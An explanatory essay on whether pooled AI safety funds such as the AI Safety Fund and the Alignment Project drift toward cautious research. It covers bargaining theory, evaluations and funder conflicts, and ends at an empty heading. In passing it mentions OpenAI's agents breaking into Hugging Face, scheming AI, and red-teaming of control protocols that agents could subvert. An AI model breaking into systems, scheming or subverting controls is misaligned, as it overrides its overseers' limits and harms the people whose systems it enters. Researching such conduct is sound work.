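# Do pooled AI safety funds drift toward lowest-common-denominator research?

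## What pooled AI safety funds are and what the claim about them says

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Outside the AI companies, much of this work depends on grants, often from a *single funder*, meaning one foundation, company or agency that decides alone what to fund. Since 2023 some of the money has come through *pooled funds*, in which several independent organisations contribute under one name and one call for proposals. Each contributor is a *member* of the fund, whether it provides money, computing or access to its models.

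The debate arises because the members of the best-known pools include companies whose own products are the subject of the research. Critics say that funders with different interests will settle on *lowest-common-denominator research*, which they choose because no member objects to it, regardless of its value. Defenders answer that a pool has scale, legitimacy and access that a single funder lacks.

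### How the money moves

A pool begins with pledges, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs. That is about a fifth of the £27 million total that ministers announced in February 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers who win a grant can also get in-kind support, such as cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

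It matters who runs a pooled fund. An outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, first ran the AI Safety Fund, the oldest of the pools discussed here. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) are also the companies that pay into the fund.

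The administrator or the members write a public call for proposals that sets out topics, funding amounts and a deadline, and often lists subjects they will not consider. Researchers apply, reviewers read the applications, and the fund signs grants with the winners. Members can influence the result at any of these points, and also after grants are awarded. For example, the AI Security Institute offers grantees help from its own alignment team in shaping their projects. This may well improve the research, but it also means that one member stays involved in the projects while they are under way.

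A pooled fund uses a rule to choose projects based on reviewers' opinions. Under a *unanimity rule*, the fund supports a project only if every member accepts it. Under a *scoring rule*, it ranks projects by their total or average score and funds the highest-ranked first. Under an *individual-choice rule*, each member chooses which projects on a shared list to support with its own money. Lightcone Commons, a platform for philanthropists, works this way. Any of these rules can be combined with a *strike right*, which lets a member remove a project from the list, either openly or through checks on applicants.

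### The kinds of research in dispute

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluations include benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. In one evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with that of the best closed models. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

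*Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking or provoking a model to find its failures. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and several partners invite such work in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, their 2026 call on the safety of many interacting AI agents. One suggestion is to pit a red team against a blue team over a control protocol, a set of procedures for keeping AI agents in check. The red team looks for ways a group of agents could subvert the protocol, and the blue team defends it.

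*Alignment research* tries to make AI systems act as intended and remain under human oversight. Some of it is close to pure mathematics. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, told the AI Security Institute that she supports work on alignment protocols with provable guarantees. A proof would cover every case that meets its assumptions, including those a capable system might find by searching for loopholes, whereas a test shows only that a system behaved well on the cases somebody thought to try.

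The critics' worry is about *contested agendas*, which are alignment research programmes whose premises or promise informed researchers dispute. One such dispute is over who should supervise AI systems. Many companies use AI to oversee AI, which is fast, and some studies suggest that AI beats people at spotting vulnerabilities in models. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google researchers founded, has raised $6.5 million on the contrary view that human judgement belongs in the process from the start. The article also describes AI safety as a coalition of camps, some of whose members regard talk of existential risk as a distraction from present harms. Almost any agenda has opponents in a field like that, so "contested" is a matter of degree.

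*Member-critical research* is research whose likely findings could embarrass or harm a member of the fund that pays for it. The clearest recent example of research that a company might not welcome was funded outside the pools. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The investigation would fully fit the definition of member-critical research if OpenAI had been paying for it through a pool.

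These categories overlap, which makes it hard to count grants by category. For example, the AI Safety Fund is funding Apollo Research to build monitors for scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims that its overseers would reject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the grant in a round that included a call for work on evaluating AI agents. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the grant belongs under evaluation or alignment.

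### The pools so far

| Pool | Year | Size | Kinds of member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | over $10 million | AI companies, foundations, an individual donor |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | £27 million by February 2026 | government bodies, AI and cloud companies, foundations, private investors |
| Call on multi-agent safety | 2026 | up to $10 million | an AI company, foundations, a government research agency |

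These are small sums for the field. Redwood runs on a single grant that is larger than the AI Safety Fund's publicly stated size. The pools also share members. Schmidt Sciences belongs to all three, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft belong to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Google helped found the AI Safety Fund, and its AI laboratory launched the multi-agent call described in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Because their membership overlaps so much, the pools amount to fewer than three independent trials of pooling, and a pattern found in all of them might reflect the preferences of a few organisations.

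Several announcements since September 2026 resemble these pools, but each differs in an important way. The closest in form is a $15 million commitment by the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI, with an open call that the foundation will manage. It is meant to help mathematicians cope with AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), so it is not a safety fund. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, a $10 million call backed by ten philanthropies, is for community-led projects in the United States. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for about $10 million with Macroscopic Ventures, concerns what countries other than the US and China can do to make AI safer. Neither of these last two calls lists an AI company among its funders, so they can't show how a pool treats criticism of a company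 that funds it.

The largest new sum is the C$300 million that Canada and Germany are giving to LawZero, the nonprofit of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money is joint, but it supports a single organisation's existing plan to build an AI system that monitors other AI systems. Two governments can evidently agree on one distinctive agenda, but a dozen members might not agree on it through an open call.

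### Three claims in one

The complaint about pooled funds bundles together three statements:

- Pools favour evaluations over other kinds of research.
- Pools avoid contested alignment agendas.
- Pools avoid research that is critical of their members.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A pool could fund only evaluations, including several that reveal that members' models help people break into computer systems. It would favour evaluations without avoiding research that criticises its members. Another pool could spend everything on disputed mathematical theories of alignment, none of which would ever embarrass a company. The Alignment Project exists to fund alignment research, so it is a poor example of a preference for evaluations. It is still unclear whether it avoids the disputed parts of alignment, or work that could hurt OpenAI or Microsoft.

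Each part of the claim also needs different evidence. A count of grants by type helps show whether funds prefer evaluations, provided that the counters agree on the types. Identifying contested agendas requires someone to judge what informed researchers disagree about. Whether a project counts as member-critical depends on what it was likely to find when the fund approved it, so a study that set out to test a member's product still counts even if the results were favorable.

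### Different causes of the same list of grants

Critics often say that pooled funds *drift*, meaning that the work they support becomes less contentious over time. A list of uncontroversial grants would not be enough to show this, because drift can only be seen by comparing earlier grants with later ones, and the pools have few rounds to compare. The AI Safety Fund has distributed two rounds of grants, and the Alignment Project has distributed one. The government said in February 2026 that a second Alignment Project round would open that summer, but the AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Applications to the multi-agent call closed only on 8 August 2026, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. The AI Safety Fund is therefore the only pool in which drift could be observed. The Forum now intends to spend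 the rest of that fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks. This narrower scope is not in itself drift, because a narrow project can be contentious.

A fund whose scope was narrow at its founding would yield the same list without any change over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* shows that independent, standardised evaluations were already among the fund's purposes when it began its first round in April 2024. A large share of evaluations in its grants would therefore match what its members set it up to do. The multi-agent call has the most explicit limits. Schmidt Sciences and its partners exclude work on the alignment, interpretability and oversight of individual AI agents. They also exclude purely conceptual or policy work and technical measures against power concentration, where some people can deploy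 far more capable agents than others. They say that other channels already cover some of these topics, that some concern single agents, and that the rest fall outside the call's technical focus.

The critics could still be right about a pool whose scope was set at its founding. Members may have settled on that scope because nobody objected to it, in which case the research was lowest-common-denominator from the start and never drifted. Or members may have chosen what they all found exciting. The multi-agent call offers some evidence of this. It lists three papers as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and all three organisations are members of the pool. Either process can produce an equally narrow call, and the text of the multi-agent call doesn't show which one led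 to it.

Applicants can also do the narrowing themselves. A researcher who sees OpenAI and Microsoft on a list of funders may decide that a study of those companies' failings is unlikely to be funded, and propose a benchmark instead. The reviewers never see the riskier idea, so they approve a cautious list without rejecting anything. Direct evidence for this is thin. Lightcone Commons describes applicants who rework their proposals to suit each funder, and funders who "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees". But it is describing philanthropy in general, and it has a reason to criticize the usual process because its platform offers an alternative.

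The list of grants is not enough to tell these causes apart. Drift would show in a comparison of successive rounds, and a narrow scope would show in the original call. Self-censorship by applicants is harder to detect because the sign of it is an absence of certain proposals from the rejected applications. The fund would be responsible if reviewers had rejected many good proposals critical of its members. If no such proposals ever arrived, the fund may still have scared applicants off, but a new selection rule would not bring those proposals in unless applicants heard of it and believed it.

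### Compared with what

The fair way to test whether pooling makes funders more cautious is to compare a fund's grants with those its members would have made separately with the same money. Any real fund looks cautious next to a critic's ideal portfolio, but that is little evidence that pooling is the cause, since the members might have been just as cautious on their own.

Suppose a company puts £6 million into a pool and a foundation puts in £4 million. On its own, the company would have spent nothing on member-critical research, and the foundation would have spent half its money, £2 million. The benchmark for the pool is then £2 million out of £10 million. If the pool spends nothing on such research, pooling has reduced funding for it by £2 million, because the foundation's money is now spent as cautiously as the company's. If the pool spends £2 million, pooling hasn't reduced that funding,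 even though one fifth may look like a low share from outside.

The example assumes that the company would have given its £6 million even without the pool. It might instead have kept the money or spent it on in-house research, in which case the pool has added £6 million of outside research. Amounts therefore matter as much as percentages, because the share of critical work can fall while the amount stays the same.

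The research that members fund alone gives a rough idea of the benchmark. Schmidt Sciences runs its own programme on trustworthy AI, whose first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment in the most advanced systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its Safeguarded AI programme supports specialists in category theory and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Both organisations therefore pay separately for technical work on AI safety that their joint call on multi-agent safety largely leaves out. The omission could mean that pooling makes members less willing to fund such work. It could equally reflect a sensible division of labour, in which members keep some research for their own programmes and use the pool for problems they share, in which case the missing topics have lost no money. We can only tell which explanation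 is right by looking at a member's total spending, inside and outside the pool.

Coefficient Giving is not a named member of any of the three pools, so its support for Redwood's pointed research shows what a determined single funder can do, but not what the pools displaced. A funder that gives on its own may also have ties to the industry. Stan reports that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money is waiting on the stock-market listings of AI companies.

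## The case that coalitions settle for research no member minds

The theory behind the critics' case comes from the study of treaties. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, formulated the *law of the least ambitious program*. It holds that when a joint measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, the measure will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) traces the law to three assumptions: decisions need everyone's consent, governments choose by weighing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

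The same logic applies to a research fund. Suppose a foundation would pay for evaluations, alignment theory and audits of whether AI companies keep their safety promises. A government agency would pay for evaluations and theory, but would rather avoid the audits because it is negotiating with the same companies over other matters. A company would pay only for evaluations. If all three must agree on each topic, the fund pays only for evaluations, even if two of the members would have ranked something else higher and all three acted in good faith.

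George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that large departures from the status quo become harder as the number of veto players, those whose agreement a change requires, grows or as their views move further apart. An extra member doesn't always matter, though. A fifth AI company with the same interests as the other four would rule out little that they hadn't already, whereas a government or a foundation with different worries might rule out a lot. On this account, the variety of members that defenders count among a pool's strengths narrows the research it funds.

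In 1988, Fritz Scharpf described a related problem, the *joint-decision trap*, after studying West German federalism and the European Community. Underdal had assumed that when talks fail, each party goes its own way. In Scharpf's cases, the parties already had a common policy, which continued when talks failed. A single satisfied member could keep that policy in place long after circumstances had changed. A pool could fall into the same trap if its list of topics dated from 2023 and one member was still content with it.

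These theories predict that a pool will start narrow and stay narrow. They don't predict drift, since a later move toward safer topics would also need every member's consent. If pools do drift, the cause must be something other than bargaining between members.

### From the founding text to the grants

A pooled fund can become cautious in four steps, and its members need to negotiate only in the first, when they write the founding text. The AI Safety Fund is an example of a fund with a founding text that every member could sign. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* made new evaluations and red-teaming techniques the fund's "primary focus". The Forum expected the results to inform the safeguards that industry, governments and civil society need. It also said the fund would help the companies keep a pledge they had made at the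 White House to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. It is hard to see why any member would object to these aims. However, the announcement contains no evidence that any member wanted a broader fund and compromised.

Reviewers then have to apply the text of the call. A call about dangerous capabilities might receive a proposal for a theory of why a system trained to be helpful could end up pursuing other goals. A generous reviewer could argue that the theory would tell evaluators what to look for, but a cautious one would give it a low mark for relevance, which is much easier to defend. Reviewers may be more cautious when they know that industry is involved. At its launch, the AI Safety Fund planned an advisory committee that would include experts from AI companies alongside independent ones. Others could guess what the company experts thought of a proposal even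 if those experts didn't speak against it.

Staff can drop a proposal before any reviewer sees it. They usually check whether applications are complete and within scope, and they know the fund will eventually need to ask its members for more money. They could easily decide that a plan to test whether a member keeps its safety promises under pressure to release a product is out of scope. Scharpf saw something similar among West German officials. After ideological battles wrecked a joint plan for education, specialists in other ministries came to treat agreement as a goal in itself and sought near-unanimity even where the law let a majority decide.

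The AI Safety Fund's staff now have a particular reason to be tactful. Even when an outside body administered the fund, the Frontier Model Forum described the fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum. Since the Forum took over, the people who handle applications have worked for an association of the companies whose models are under study. This isn't evidence that they have dropped anything to avoid trouble.

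Finally, applicants learn from the list of winners. If a fund supports benchmarks in its first round, it will receive more benchmark proposals in the second, including some from people who would prefer to work on something else. This is the most likely source of drift, because a fund's grants can become tamer from round to round even if its rules and its members' opinions stay the same.

Small amounts of caution add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 27 researchers have good ideas for work that could embarrass a member. A third of them decide not to apply, which leaves 18 proposals. Staff set aside a third of those as out of scope, and reviewers mark a third of the remaining 12 below the funding line, which leaves eight. More than two thirds of the critical work is lost, even though each stage removes only a third and no member objects to anything.

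The fund's files would contain little evidence of this beyond some low marks for relevance and some polite letters about scope. A fund with no censorship would have much the same files, so the critics' explanation is hard to refute. One way to tell the two kinds of fund apart would be to submit pairs of proposals that differ only in whether the product being tested belongs to a member.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* argues that capture begins once funding weakens a recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder, whether or not the recipient is using that capacity. This is a reasonable warning about how institutions decay, but it sets too low a bar for judging pooled funds, since a researcher who depends on a grant from a single company would count as equally captured.

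### Why evaluations suit every member

Evaluations suit a coalition that wants work nobody minds. In *What's the Deal with Evals*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, a user called quinn asked why funders liked evaluations so much. One commenter replied that theoretical research often produces nothing tangible and policy work often changes no policy, while an evaluation gives its funder a concrete result to show. The commenter added that AI companies like evaluations, so the work gets used and the funder stays on good terms with the companies.

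Members who want opposite things can use the same test. If a test measures whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a regulator might use it to decide what to demand of the model's developer. The developer might use it to decide whether the model is ready to release, and then cite the result to reassure customers. The two can pay for the test together without agreeing on how strict the law should be.

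Evaluations also let members avoid taking sides on whether current methods can make much more capable systems safe. An engineer who trusts those methods and a theorist who expects them to fail can both want to know how well a model hacks. They would find it harder to agree on funding a new theory of alignment, because people usually want one when they think existing methods won't be enough. A company that paid for such work would be backing the view that its own safety plan has a gap. Some companies may be willing to do that, but it takes more conviction than funding a benchmark.

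People also disagree about whether evaluations are as harmless as this suggests. In the comments on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one commenter thought people choose evaluations because they see them as "completely cooperative and non-adversarial". Another replied that this stops being true once the results call for action that developers won't like.

Quinn also warns against asking philanthropists for what "capitalism gives you for free". Companies need some evaluations anyway, to develop and sell their products. If a pool pays for those evaluations, its foundations are covering a cost the companies would have met themselves, and that money can't go to work that no company would buy. The objection doesn't apply to evaluations that companies would never commission, so a critic has to show which kind a pool has been funding.

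### Who makes the complaint

Several AI safety researchers have complained about company money or cautious funders, but few of these complaints are about pooled funds. The clearest exception is *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated web page from soon after the AI Safety Fund's launch. It cites that fund as an example of money going mainly to red-teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It argues that the big AI companies favour research that fits their own strengths and largely neglect alignment theory, adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail) and work on understanding the inner workings of small models. It also argues that researchers outside the companies will be more comfortable saying when a company acts irresponsibly. The writers mention their own grantees, so they represent a competing funder and have an interest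 in the conclusion.

Their explanation also differs from the one Underdal's law would give. They blame the companies' preferences, whereas a lowest common denominator results from compromise between members with different preferences. The two explanations call for opposite remedies. Adding foundations and governments should dilute the companies' influence, but if the problem is compromise, each new member with its own sensitivities could make the fund narrower still.

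A broader complaint is that the whole field prefers easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks the ideas that spread are those that lead to tractable projects, whether or not they address what is most likely to kill everyone. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024) argues that much of the work on evaluations follows the reasoning that something must be done and this is something. If these criticisms are right, they weaken the case against pools in particular, because a single funder choosing among the same applicants would probably make similar grants.

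Gabriel Alfour is the harshest of these critics. He co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and advises ControlAI, a policy nonprofit, according to the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, accuses most AI policy organisations of worrying about respectability when most politicians have never heard of the risk of extinction. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* is evidently also by Alfour, since it refers to *The Spectre* as the writer's own article. It attacks the UK's AI Security Institute and two organisations that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. Alfour claims that all three avoid talk of extinction, and so appeal to funders who care about the risk but don't want to say so publicly.

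Alfour's most relevant claim is that insiders have told him they can't criticise AI companies in public because they would lose access to the companies' models. The companies decide whether evaluators can use their models, when, and under what terms of secrecy. Alfour doesn't name the insiders, but he quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that some of its work had been under a non-disclosure agreement, which left METR without formal permission to alert anyone to a concern. One commenter disliked the post and rejected Alfour's inferences from staff who move between companies and evaluators, but thought the worry about access was a much better criticism. The same worry applies to pools because some of them offer model access or credits along with grants, and an applicant could reasonably fear losing both.

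Alfour is the only one of these writers who criticises a government body at any length. He describes it as an organisation that sticks to evaluations, which fits badly with the fact that it also runs the Alignment Project. He also ends by recommending that donors support ControlAI.

Members' spending outside the fund provides some indirect evidence. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a member of the AI Safety Fund, has separately supported the AI Disclosures Project. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, project researchers Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from universities and from leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such a comparison could well embarrass a company, and the foundation paid for it outside the fund it shares with those companies. The critics would expect this, but it could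 again be a simple division of labour, since a survey of published papers would be an odd project for a fund for testing models.

### When the least enthusiastic member doesn't win

The main theoretical reply is that Underdal's law holds only under certain conditions, and a research fund may not meet them. One condition, stated in the law itself, is that the parties consider each measure on its merits alone. Members of a fund can instead agree on a package. A foundation might accept five benchmarks that it finds dull in return for one theoretical project that a company finds pointless. Such trades should be easier in a fund than in most treaty talks, because a fund makes many separate grants.

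Underdal himself accepted that a reluctant party might give way in response to a side payment, argument or pressure. Hovi and Sprinz describe how this happened in the 1980s, when European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants. Britain wanted the weakest limits, and every government had a veto. The others won over Britain's allies with compensation until Britain stood alone, and it then made concessions. Foundations in a pool can bargain too, because companies presumably value the credibility they get from independent partners. A foundation could lend its name only if the pool funded a broader list of topics.

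A fund can also operate without unanimity. European rules on catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every government had a veto, and an ambitious agreement became possible after a change to majority voting. A scoring rule could have a similar effect in a pool, since one hostile reviewer lowers a project's average without blocking it. But practice can differ from the formal rules. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental agreements, in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules that governments follow in practice. Scharpf likewise found that a habit of unanimity could develop where no law required it. A pool that ranks projects by score may still be reluctant to fund one that an important member would strongly oppose.

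Even a strict veto can protect ambitious work once the work is under way. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could block their removal. Similarly, if a pool's founding text commits it to contested alignment research, and the text can be changed only by unanimous consent, any member that supports the research can stop the others from narrowing it. This protection is weaker in a fund than in the Security Council because the money runs out, and a disappointed member can decline to pay into the next round.

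The order in which a pool considers projects can also affect which ones it funds. Suppose a pool has money for one more grant, and its two members, a company and a foundation, must both agree. The company prefers a benchmark and the foundation prefers a theory project, but each would accept the other's choice rather than leave the money unspent. If the theory project comes up first, the company can reject it, knowing that the foundation will then accept the benchmark. If the order is reversed, the foundation can use the same tactic to get the theory project. The project considered last wins, as long as neither member can credibly threaten to leave the money unspent. Whoever sets the agenda, probably the pool's administrator, therefore has some power over the result.

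Not every member has a real veto, either. In 1998 Underdal restricted his law to *pivotal* parties, those that an agreement can't do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. The Alignment Project could probably continue without OpenAI's fifth of the money. A company's contribution would be harder to replace if it were access to a model that nobody else has.

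Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, draws a more drastic lesson from Underdal, that countries should limit key agreements to the few participants that matter most. To fund more criticism of AI companies, a pool could follow this advice by excluding the companies, but it would then need to get money and model access elsewhere.

These replies are a strong answer to the idea that the most reluctant member must always get its way, but they do less to answer the worry about reviewers, staff and applicants, because members can only bargain over proposals that reach them. A foundation can't trade five benchmarks for an audit of a company's safety promises if no researcher has offered to do the audit. To get such proposals, the pool would probably have to ask for that work explicitly in its call for proposals, and its members would have to agree to the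 wording first.

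## The case that pooling widens what gets funded

The critics worry about good proposals that never reach a pool. Defenders of pooling answer that a pool also brings in money, people and equipment that would otherwise stay out of AI safety research. Their evidence comes mainly from the Alignment Project, and most of it from announcements by the project's members, who have an interest in the conclusion.

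### Bigger grants and one application

The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project and also makes grants by itself through its Challenge Fund. The Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page. The Alignment Project offers £50,000 to £1 million. A £200,000 grant might pay one or two researchers for a couple of years, while £1 million could support a team.

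The pool was also large for the field when it launched. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the launch sum at about $20 million. It estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) This comparison slightly overstates the pool's relative size, because it sets a whole fund against one year of one funder's grants. ARIA, a member of the pool, had already announced a larger sum, £59 million, for its own Safeguarded AI programme.

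Pooling also saves applicants work, because several funders can consider the same proposal, but the members' money stays partly separate. Under the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to a grant. Canada offered up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that its researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang were funded through Canada's own programme.

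Pooling also saves donors work. OpenAI joined in February 2026, five months after the first round had closed to applications. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review. To spend the same £5.6 million alone, OpenAI would have had to write a call for proposals, find reviewers and wait for applications. The scale argument is strongest if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the money for its own researchers.

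### One grant larger than the pool

Coefficient Giving has since shown that a large sum for alignment doesn't require a pool. In the summer of 2026 it awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that puts theory first and hopes to automate much of its research with AI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, leads it. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

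The Alignment Project's pooled £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI gave for its own contribution. The base of Resolution's grant is about three times that amount, and the full grant is more than four times. Coefficient Giving's earlier grant to Redwood was about as large as the pool.

The single funder was also faster. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project opened applications at the end of July 2025, planned to tell applicants its decisions in November, and announced its grants the following February. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit needs enough cash to start work before its first payment.

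Two more of Resolution's founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. In Resolution's launch post, the founders argue against spreading money thinly because they think progress in one area of theory can fill gaps in another, provided the researchers talk often. For example, in debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Game theory might show that honest arguments win when both sides play as well as they can, but that is useless if ordinary training never gets the systems to play that well. Learning theory could help show whether it does. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives within a few years, they will have time for only a few exchanges. By that reasoning, spreading £27 million across 60 projects in eight countries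 slows progress.

Concentration also has drawbacks, some of which Resolution's founders acknowledge. They expect a large organisation to raise money more easily than a group of small ones. They may also hire experienced researchers whom other new groups need, and they don't plan to train early-career researchers. They have a small budget for grants to others and say they will recommend smaller organisations to funders. A mathematician with an unusual idea who didn't want to join Resolution would still have had a better chance of funding from the Alignment Project.

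The scale argument is strongest for the pool's smaller or less experienced members. A Canadian institute with $1 million to give, or a company that doesn't want to set up its own review process, can reach applicants around the world through someone else's call for proposals. Coefficient Giving could presumably have made 60 small grants by itself, so neither large grants nor numerous ones require pooling, but very few funders have that much money or that many staff.

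### Researchers from other fields

Defenders also claim that a government-run fund reaches people who would never apply to an AI safety foundation. An economist might know nothing about the foundation, or might associate it with a movement they dislike. But researchers and their university departments are already familiar with government grants.

The Alignment Project tried to attract such people. The AI Security Institute's call welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences said the project's design would help draw talented people from other fields. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped them improve their proposals. That help should matter most to newcomers, who may know their own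 discipline well but not which alignment problems most need it.

Some of the first grants went to people with distinguished careers in other fields. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result overall, and on information design, which studies who should know what. One of their questions is how much an AI system should remember. A designer can deliberately make a system forget something, which is hard to do with a human employee, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour.

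Another project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed one whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at larger scale and examine whether it can steer training toward better-aligned solutions.

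These grants show that the pool reached well beyond the usual AI safety organisations, but the institute's announcement doesn't include a count of grantees who were new to alignment. LawZero, one of the three recipients it highlights, was already a safety organisation. The optimiser existed before the grant, so the pool may have drawn existing research toward alignment rather than started a new line of work. The grantees' earlier publications would show how many had already worked on alignment, but it would take a survey to find out whether they would have turned down the same money from a foundation.

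The government's involvement, rather than the pooling, might be what attracts academics. ARIA supports category theorists through its own programme, and the AI Security Institute had funded 20 projects on the wider effects of AI on society before the Alignment Project began. Adding OpenAI and Microsoft as backers could put off academics who distrust those companies. Private money can also attract mathematicians. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit. Few professors would take that risk, though, and a grant lets them try alignment research without resigning.

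Several members together can give alignment a standing that one government can't. Transformer called the launch another endorsement of alignment's legitimacy and urgency. When bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia support the same research as companies and foundations, alignment is harder to dismiss as the concern of one movement. The UK government also presented alignment as a way to build trust in AI and so encourage people to use it. That framing may appeal to researchers who dislike talk of extinction, although Alfour would presumably see it as more of the respectability he complains about.

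### Computing, models and expert help

Grantees may need things that are hard to get with cash alone. When the Alignment Project launched, Amazon Web Services offered it up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer named Anthropic as another source of computing. The pool also offers expert advice and a route to venture capital for researchers who want to start a company, though a single organisation could provide almost any of these on its own.

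| Support | Who could give it alone | What a pool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | A cloud company | Outside reviewers help to choose who benefits |
| Credits for commercial models | An AI company | Outside reviewers help to choose who benefits |
| Expert sponsor | A government institute or a company | Advice from more than one organisation |
| Venture capital | An investor | A list of projects that experts have assessed |
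| All of these with a cash grant | Few organisations | One package to suit the project |

The Challenge Fund already gives shortlisted applicants a research sponsor, so a fund doesn't need to be pooled to offer one. The Alignment Project can combine a salary, cloud credits and an adviser who knows the field in one grant, which is harder to get elsewhere. The combination matters because a researcher with no salary can make little use of cloud credits, and a salary won't pay for large experiments.

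Outside reviewers may matter more than the credits. A company that gives away credits on its own might prefer researchers whose work promotes its products or who could become customers. In a pool, experts from other organisations can direct the credits to whoever has the best use for them. Grantees might also feel freer to publish results unfavourable to the company if it didn't choose them, although it could still restrict their use of its models later.

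Credits let researchers run a commercial model much as a paying customer would, which is enough for many experiments. They don't provide deeper access, such as to the model's parameters or unreleased versions. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective employees, but doesn't list it among the benefits for grantees.

Resolution's founders expect companies to keep some of their best models from wide release for long periods. Companies may then refuse to share those models with outside groups that lack strong security. Small groups can't easily afford that security, but a large organisation can spread the cost over many projects. If that is right, researchers will get better access by joining a big, secure organisation than by winning a small grant from a pool with many members. Resolution can also use its grant to buy computing directly, so credits are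 most valuable to small teams.

OpenAI's own reasons for giving further weaken the access argument. The company says research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power suits companies like itself. It wants outsiders to pursue foundational and conceptual ideas, many of which require little more than time and a salary.

### Research that no single funder would choose

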